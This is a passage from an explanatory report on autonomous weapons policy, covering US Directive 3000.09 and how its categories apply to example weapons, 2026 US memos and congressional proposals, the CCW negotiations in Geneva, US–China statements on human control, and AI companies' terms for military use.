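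The argument is based on how such systems could interact rather than on a war that started this way, so it is hard to say how likely the danger is. It still weakens Michael's claim that firing in space is low risk, because an American interceptor that destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite might kill nobody and still cause a crisis. Leaving the decision to strike back to people would contain much of the danger. It would slow the defence only a little, because the system could still automatically shoot down whatever was approaching.

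### A delay or a permanent ban

A weapon that never misidentified a target and recognised every surrender would answer the objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable, and would remove most of the difficulty of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. With better sensors, it could also detect a bus beside a launcher and abort the strike, although the ICRC insists that such features don't by themselves satisfy the duty of precaution. Fewer false alarms would reduce the risk of accidental war. These objections support delaying full automation until tests show that the weapon is good enough. A fair test would compare it with trained crews facing the same targets, including wounded soldiers and enemy decoys.

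The arguments from dignity and refusal would remain even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes. Part of the problem with proportionality would also remain, because no sensor can measure how many civilian deaths are acceptable in destroying a tank. A person could make that judgement in advance, but would have to keep it up to date. The responsibility gap would shrink as mistakes became rarer, and legislators could close much of the rest, so it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

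The arguments from dignity and refusal support a permanent ban mainly on weapons that attack people. They give no reason to forbid a laser that burns drones. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC proposes a similar division, calling for a ban on only two categories of autonomous weapons, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people.

A ban on unpredictable weapons is in effect temporary, because it would stop covering a weapon once people could predict and explain its effects. A permanent ban on targeting people is harder to justify on the ICRC's legal grounds. In its paper, the ICRC leaves ethics aside and relies heavily on the difficulty of recognising surrender and injury, which engineers may one day overcome. The ICRC also argues that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, however capable the machine. Schmitt answers that the people who set a weapon's limits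 have already made that judgement. To counter him, supporters of a permanent ban probably need the argument from refusal, which doesn't depend on the weapon making mistakes.

The two sides also disagree about timing. The ICRC argues that bans work best before armed forces come to depend on a weapon. Schmitt called a ban premature in 2013, partly because no such weapons had "even left the drawing board". That reason no longer holds after the drone attacks in Ukraine. Schmitt also argued that a ban might deny commanders a weapon that spares civilians, which is still possible.

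## United States policy and the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has no law that bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each strike. Its main rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved that January.

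US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects news reports that say otherwise. People have misread the directive in opposite ways. A former official whose office wrote the 2023 version recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners imagined a secret Pentagon stockpile of killer robots, while many people at the Pentagon thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the US is developing any, but they have said it may have to build them if its competitors do.

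### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, and its glossary defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The 2012 version had "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. Dropping "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

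An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but it is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still, on its own, find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target.

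The boundary therefore depends heavily on what counts as a specific target group. The glossary's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who sends a drone to look for any tank of that model has not selected targets, as they would have by marking four tanks in a field.

None of this depends on how advanced the weapon is. When the Pentagon published the 2023 version, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

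### Why "appropriate" and why "judgment"

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials left the word open on purpose. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called it "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. "Judgment" is also broader than control. It means people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not steer it or approve each shot.

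US officials might prefer a standard of judgement to "meaningful human control", the standard many other states want in a treaty, because of weapons such as a ship's automated gun. A captain who switches on the gun after checking that no airliner is nearby has exercised judgement but has not controlled any particular shot. Under a standard of control, opponents could argue that the gun was illegal, although hardly anyone wants sailors to wait for approval while a missile approaches. The US government also argued in 2018 that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If so, more direct human control could sometimes do more harm.

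The same flexibility makes the standard hard to enforce, because the directive sets no numerical limit on how large an area an autonomous weapon may search, for how long, or how many targets it may strike. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so if a commander intends it to patrol a border for a month, the time limit is a month.

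### Tests, reviews and exceptions

The testing rules are more specific. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within its limits, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. If its communications are jammed, it can't get instructions, so it would have to break off. After a software change, testers must run further tests to confirm that the safety features still work.

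The directive also requires the armed forces to minimise failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Under this definition, the risk need not be the lowest possible, and the Pentagon decides what level is acceptable.

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A new algorithm, kind of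 target or environment can require another review if it changes the weapon substantially.

Four kinds of weapon don't need these approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking materiel (equipment rather than people) in a sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or ships, again by attacking materiel
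- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

These weapons still have to meet the judgement standard and pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The judgement standard and the testing rules would still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that anyone had followed them.

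The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapon systems. The last of these leaves out software such as Maven that only recommends targets. The directive applies to a program that ranks targets inside a missile launcher, but not to one that does the same job on a laptop at headquarters. It also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not cover police, border agencies or the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

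The strike on the school in Minab shows how much this leaves out. If a person selected the building, as the published accounts suggest, the missile was semi-autonomous at most and needed no senior review, and the directive did not cover Maven. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. The directive's rules on how people use weapons would apply to those commanders, but its reviews of new weapons would not have helped.

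### A gun, a drone and a swarm

Suppose a base has a gun that shoots down incoming drones and rockets, with a soldier at a console who can switch it off. The gun is an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets once it is on. It needs testing but is exempt from senior approval because an operator supervises it, it attacks objects rather than people, and it protects a staffed base. If the Army reprogrammed it to shoot at people climbing the fence, it would lose the exemption and need both senior reviews.

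Emil Michael's laser, which would shoot down drones over a base while the soldiers slept, is a less certain case. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design allows an operator to intervene, so the laser arguably qualifies even when nobody is awake at the console. A reviewer could object that a sleeping soldier exercises no judgement. But this kind of laser doesn't need a senior review if the Pentagon classes it as supervised, so the reviewer might never see it.

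The second weapon is an attack drone. Its operator marks a truck on the screen. Jamming then cuts the link, but the drone follows the truck and hits it. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, which allows such weapons to guide themselves to a target that an operator has selected. It needs no senior review, even though nobody can call off the attack after the link fails.

If the drone's designers add a backup mode that lets it attack another truck of the same type when it loses sight of the first, it becomes an autonomous weapon. It then needs both reviews, even if its operators rarely use that mode, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode. But if a drone without this mode follows the wrong truck, it remains semi-autonomous. Under the directive, that mistake is an unintended engagement, which testing should make rare.

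The third weapon is a swarm of drones sent to attack any vehicle in an area. "Any vehicle" is a general class rather than a specific target group, so the swarm is autonomous. Drawing a boundary around the area does not change that, because no operator has selected the vehicles the drones will find there. None of the exemptions fits this attack, so the Pentagon would have to approve the swarm before developing it and again before fielding it, unless the deputy secretary waived the reviews.

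The reviewers might still approve a swarm that searches a stretch of desert for twenty minutes after surveillance has found only enemy armour there. Ordering the swarm to attack any vehicle on a busy road would break the law of war, which the directive requires users to follow, because many of the vehicles would be civilian. The swarm's legality therefore depends heavily on where a commander sends it, which the reviewers can restrict in advance but can't decide for each mission.

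Nobody outside the government can be sure whether the Pentagon has approved a weapon like this. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that US forces do not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and says it is aware of no reports to the contrary. But the directive only requires approval for such weapons and does not show whether officials have granted it. The same article says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

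### Did the January 2026 memo remove the standard?

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's secondary name for the Pentagon, issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One was an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", which the department addressed to its senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026).

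In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) stated that this memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The article quotes no passage that removes it. It argues that the memo gives priority to adopting AI quickly, which would conflict with the standard. That is a reason to worry about how the Pentagon will apply the standard, but not evidence that the standard has been repealed.

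Later documents also count against the claim. The Congressional Research Service updated its primer on 26 March, more than two months after the memo, and still described the judgement requirement as current policy. In June the president ordered an update to the directive, which would make little sense if the memo had already replaced it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) also treats the requirement as existing policy.

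The memo could still weaken the directive in practice. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets every month and can waive any "non-statutory requirement" that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The directive is not a statute, and its two rounds of senior review slow delivery, so the board's power, taken literally, could extend to them, although the directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary. The memo also began the dispute with AI companies over "any lawful use" of their models. That phrase leaves Pentagon policy in place, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, even if a company relies on it as a safeguard.

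The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review of it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The president's order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, but it does not mention human judgement as a goal of the update. A machine that decides whether to go to war would be hard to reconcile with that definition, but the definition doesn't require anyone to approve a particular target. The order also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct what a system does. A drone that selects targets after losing its link would fail that test if the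 Pentagon applied it strictly, which it probably won't, since the order's main aim is to speed up the use of AI.

### What a new version should define

In July 2026, an article in Just Security argued that the update should keep the directive's basic categories but clarify two of their limits. One is the specific target group. In the article's example, surveillance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

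It should matter whether the drones can tell those tanks from others. If they have tracked each tank since the commander approved the attack, they are still pursuing targets that a person selected. If they recognise only the model of tank, they are searching for a type of target, which the glossary excludes. The Pentagon could settle this by requiring the swarm to break off or contact an operator once it loses track of the group, much as the directive already requires when a weapon exceeds its limits of time and area.

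Just Security's other concern is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out tasks with many steps. Suppose an agent at headquarters picks a truck and sends its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and attacks. The drone by itself doesn't look autonomous, because it did not select the truck. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because an operator would have to select the target, and an operator has to be a person. So neither definition clearly fits the drone, even though the attack is fully automated.

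CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the kill chain as a weapon system, so that the agent and the drone would count as one autonomous weapon. This would close the gap, but it could also subject every program that sorts surveillance images to a review designed for missiles. Maven's developers used to revise it every 90 days, and three senior officials could not seriously examine each change to software revised that often. A narrower rule could cover only software that can send a strike order without a person's approval. It would cover the agent but not Maven as Palantir and the Army describe it, so it would not address officers who approve whatever the software recommends.

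### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary of defense must report any change to the directive to Congress within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. These laws make it harder for the Pentagon to drop the reviews quietly, but it does not need Congress's permission to drop them.

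The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the judgement standard and the senior reviews into law, according to Liang. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Such records might have let the military say whether AI had helped choose the target when Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died in Iraq.

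These rules could be stricter than the directive, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted them. Nobody can supervise or stop a swarm whose communications are jammed, so strictly requiring both abilities would rule out the weapon with the strongest military case. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it probably did not intend that result. The rules would also depend on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

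The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona promoted this as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. But a commander can be responsible for a strike without having approved it. If a weapon selects its own target, the commander can still be responsible, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep.

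The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. But it is broader in one respect, which would address the directive's largest omission. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its supporters want to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection because they worry about AI that generates target lists.

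Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive's definition uses "select and engage". With "or", a drone that follows the truck its operator chose would count as autonomous, since it engages the truck on its own. Many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades would also count, unless the bill exempted them. This broader definition would give the reviewers far more weapons to examine, most of them less worrying than the swarm.

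Congress must also decide whether to create the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. A new command of this kind needs a law, but Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass one, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Despite the command's name, these need not act alone, since a person can pilot them or select their targets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December, so none of the proposed rules had become law.

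Nuclear weapons are the one case in which Congress has clearly favoured a human decision. The 2025 defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, not a ban. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties first sought in 2023. It would still allow software to choose the targets, so a president could pick from a list of strike plans that AI had drawn up. A separate bill by Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would prevent this by banning AI from nuclear targeting.

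## Other states, the UN talks and "meaningful human control"

Many governments want to go further than the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. It spread quickly, partly because it is hard to argue against. Governments that use similar words still disagree about whether a person must approve each target.

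### What the phrase requires

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token control, such as a soldier pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Campaigners and the ICRC want limits on the type of target, the area and the time, and they want a person to be able to intervene.

The munition that circles over a valley looking for missile launchers should ignore a bus if it may attack only launchers. If it may search only that valley for twenty minutes, what the commander knew at launch will probably still be true when it dives. A video link and an abort button let someone stop the attack if the situation has changed.

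The US standard of judgement can be met at launch, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards. Meaningful human control has to last until the strike, so careful planning on the first day of a month-long patrol would not be enough.

With tight enough limits, though, a careful launch might count as control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks asked governments whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, the two standards differ much less, and the main issue is how tight the limits are.

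Jamming can remove an operator's ability to intervene. A treaty that always required this ability would therefore forbid drones that choose a target after losing their link. Waiving the requirement would leave only the other limits on such drones.

Negotiators eventually combined the two standards into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners accepted the new wording. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the content of the requirement as more important than the term.

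### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the design and use of the others. A joint paper by several delegations describes this approach as widely supported (United Nations, 2025). States disagree about which weapons to ban.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The other rule would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles,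 tanks, military radars and warships.

The second rule is meant to keep autonomous weapons from attacking targets whose status can change, such as a bus that carried soldiers but is back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

The ICRC's proposed rules would permit some of the weapons already in use and forbid others. Harpy could still attack air-defence radars, if it also met the other limits. The quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar could not search for soldiers. Russia could not send a drone to pick out a propane tank at a petrol station, because a propane tank is not military by nature. Although the rules would stop machines from searching for people, an autonomous weapon could still search for battle tanks, and destroying one often kills its crew.

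One objection to the rule is that an enemy could escape autonomous weapons by moving troops in ordinary lorries, though a person could still choose to attack those lorries. The rule would hamper an armed force most where jamming is heavy and its enemy relies on civilian vehicles, as many armed groups do.

Human Rights Watch also wants to ban any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control, whatever it attacks. This ban would cover a radar-hunting weapon designed to roam without limits, which the ICRC's two added rules alone would not cover.

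### What China means by an unacceptable weapon

China has said it opposes some autonomous weapons, but its definition covers very few. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It is autonomous, with no human intervention or control during its entire task.
- Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
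- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings until it exceeds what people expected of it.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five conditions to count as unacceptable. A munition that chooses which truck to attack but has an abort button fails the third. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar cut their links and may have attacked indiscriminately, but nobody has reported that they taught themselves new abilities, so they would fall outside the definition too. It is hard to name any weapon in service that would meet it. Armed forces are also unlikely to want such a weapon, because a commander gains nothing from one that can't be stopped and behaves in ways its makers did not expect.

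The same paper describes "acceptable" weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, including the ability to suspend them at any time. A state could therefore support a ban on China's terms and still build drones that select and strike targets without human approval. In 2018, China also called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

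The UK once used a similarly demanding definition. Its 2017 military doctrine called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said the UK had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. A drone that recognises and attacks a tank doesn't need to understand intent, so this policy ruled out very little. In 2018, a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments.

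Russia's papers for the UN talks have described a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned system "other than ordnance". Russia could use that wording to argue that a one-way attack drone such as the Molniya isn't an autonomous weapon, because the drone is itself the munition.

### What other governments want

British policy now comes closer to the campaigners' language. According to The Cove, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on military AI require "appropriate human oversight", and a broader policy document refers to "meaningful human control" achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement". This wording doesn't commit the UK to having a person approve each target, since the appropriate involvement may depend on the context, and it doesn't commit the UK to a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the British delegate asked for a way forward that could "command broad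 support". This quotation and the other government statements from that meeting come from its automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia told the meeting it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that autonomous weapons have big advantages. It called human control important for complying with the law, but insisted that each state should decide what form that control takes. By that standard, Russia could count programming a drone's destination as human control and let the drone's software choose the target.

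Israel has long opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats have argued at the UN talks that existing law is enough and that these weapons could make attacks more accurate. Israel's state-owned aerospace company makes and sells Harpy, which a broad ban could affect.

Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person, although its former defence minister has described tests of such systems in occupied Crimea. It has an obvious reason to avoid a treaty restricting these weapons, since if Russia rejected the treaty, it would bind Ukraine but not the country that invaded it.

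Before the main conference in November, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed treaty negotiations. In September, Austria said that humans "must always remain in control" and warned that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Mexico wanted firmer rules on predictability and bias, and New Zealand asked for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Panama suggested limiting the meetings to five days if governments merely renewed the old mandate, since the meetings would only repeat ten years of discussion.

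None of the seven is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, so they would give up less than Russia or the United States. They also have a security reason for their position, because a country without such weapons may one day have to face them.

Several governments took positions between the two camps. France was willing to accept either a mandate to negotiate or an alternative. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore doubted the value of a treaty that the main developers of the weapons did not join. In its statement, China called for a "mutually acceptable" mandate but did not say whether the result should be binding.

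### How the experts' text became weaker

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any party can block a decision because the CCW works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings on a possible set of rules. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

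According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an early version of the draft, from November 2024, would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement.

By December 2025 the ban had become an obligation in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The text still includes the need for human judgement and control, but Human Rights Watch complained that it did not make clear that a weapon lacking such control should be banned. The difference matters before a war as well as during one, because a clear ban would give a state a strong reason not to buy a weapon that nobody can control, while an obligation would let it buy the weapon and promise to use it properly.

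Under the December version, states were not to acquire autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, except the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. It also limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, as the ICRC wanted. The chair's July 2026 draft dropped that limit and did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered it a strong basis for negotiations.

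The experts held their last meeting in the week ending 4 September. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that countries would agree on anything. They adopted a text, but only after large cuts. The Washington Post later investigated how this happened, and *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) summarised its findings for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. According to the summary, the United States and Russia pushed through deletions in a closed session, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, so quickly that smaller delegations could not keep up. Each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had.

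The main changes, as the ICRC described the draft and as the Post and several delegations described the result, were these:

| Subject | Before the final session | Text adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Ban on use if the effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires | No explicit ban |
| Human role | Human judgement and control, with detailed practical measures | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect, with less practical guidance |
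| Targets identified by AI | A person reviews them before the strike | Deleted |
| Reliability | Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Deleted, though people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
| Ethics | Users take ethical considerations into account | Deleted |

The deleted review of targets mattered most for full automation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Read strictly, it would have ruled out fully automated engagements, because a person would have had to check every target before each strike. A looser reading might have let someone approve a list of targets in advance, but the adopted text doesn't require even that.

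The new wording on control could also cover judgement exercised at launch. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". This seems to resolve the chair's earlier question in favour of states that want to count decisions made before a weapon selects its target. The United States specifically praised the paragraphs on control and judgement.

Diplomats disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France said the report confirmed it, with "clear prohibitions". Cuba regretted its loss, and Brazil said the prohibitions had been diluted. They may have disagreed partly because the remaining prohibitions largely repeat existing law. A ban on using autonomous weapons against civilians adds little, for example, because the law already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon.

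The US had few obvious domestic reasons to object to the deleted rules. Several of them resemble the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as Xinhua noted in its summary, but the White House had already ordered an update to that directive. The US delegate explained publicly that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified ones.

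The experts agreed on a definition after years of failing to do so. The agreement may be shallow, as the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests: "Consensus Without Agreement?" Colombia wanted future work to take account of the chair's statements on how to interpret the definition, which suggests that not everyone reads it the same way.

In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result", while Austria said it was "quite below our expectations", but both were prepared to build on it. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that even the weakened version was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

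### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its main task on autonomous weapons was to decide what the experts should do next. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Supporters of a binding agreement were in the majority. By early September, more than 70 states had backed the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.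 Even by Jurist's description, the 98 would make up about three-quarters of the CCW's membership if all of them belong to it.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In September its delegate had asked for several more years of expert work, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.

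Their argument about existing law has some merit. Indiscriminate attacks are illegal whether a person or a program picks the target, and a new treaty would not change that. But existing law places duties on people and states without specifying how long a weapon may search or whether anyone has to supervise it. Two governments can therefore accept the same duties and still disagree about whether a drone may hunt for a day without a communications link. According to ThePrint, in den Bosch said some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

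*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording over the week of UN talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account comes from people who were in closed meetings. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

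By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they haven't agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant.

During the night the majority made a series of concessions. It first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other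 phrase was gone.

Løvold's headline blames both powers, but in this account Russia made the last refusals. The United States may have been content to let Russia take the blame for an outcome both countries preferred.

The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This is a small step forward from the old mandate, which asked them only to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025).

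The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is the two-tier approach again, although the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions or restrictions. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" but concedes that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

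Consensus gives opponents several more opportunities to stop a treaty. They can weaken the text while the experts write it, insist on a non-binding form, or reject the finished document. They can block a word without defending a position of their own, and supporters must then accept a weaker one or get no agreement.

Governments could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States have not joined either of those treaties. Singapore's objection applies here, since a treaty without the leading military powers would not cover many of the most important autonomous weapons. It could still bind many smaller buyers and make selling the weapons embarrassing. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that moving them out of the CCW would deepen the divisions between states.

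### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China also discussed human control directly when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

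US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese text is about AI in general.

Even if both governments wrote Bessent's sentence into a treaty, it wouldn't settle whether a person must approve each target, because a commander who launches a swarm is involved in a military decision. China's phrase is no stricter if it still means what it meant in the 2022 working paper, which allowed highly autonomous weapons under human control.

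The two countries were more precise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, after President Biden met Xi in Lima, both governments published accounts affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out one form of full automation, in which a machine decides to launch. It is a political statement with no means of verification, and it doesn't forbid AI in the warning systems and target lists a president would rely on. Unlike the Shenzhen statements, though, it identifies the decision that must stay with a person.

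## What AI and defence companies refuse and what they permit

No treaty or US law requires a person to approve each target, so a company that refuses to let its software choose targets can be stricter than the governments it sells to. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused and lost its Pentagon business as a result. Its main competitors accepted the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of their models. One of them, OpenAI, also announced a limit on autonomous weapons that sounds much like Anthropic's, although the companies' contracts differ more than their announcements do.

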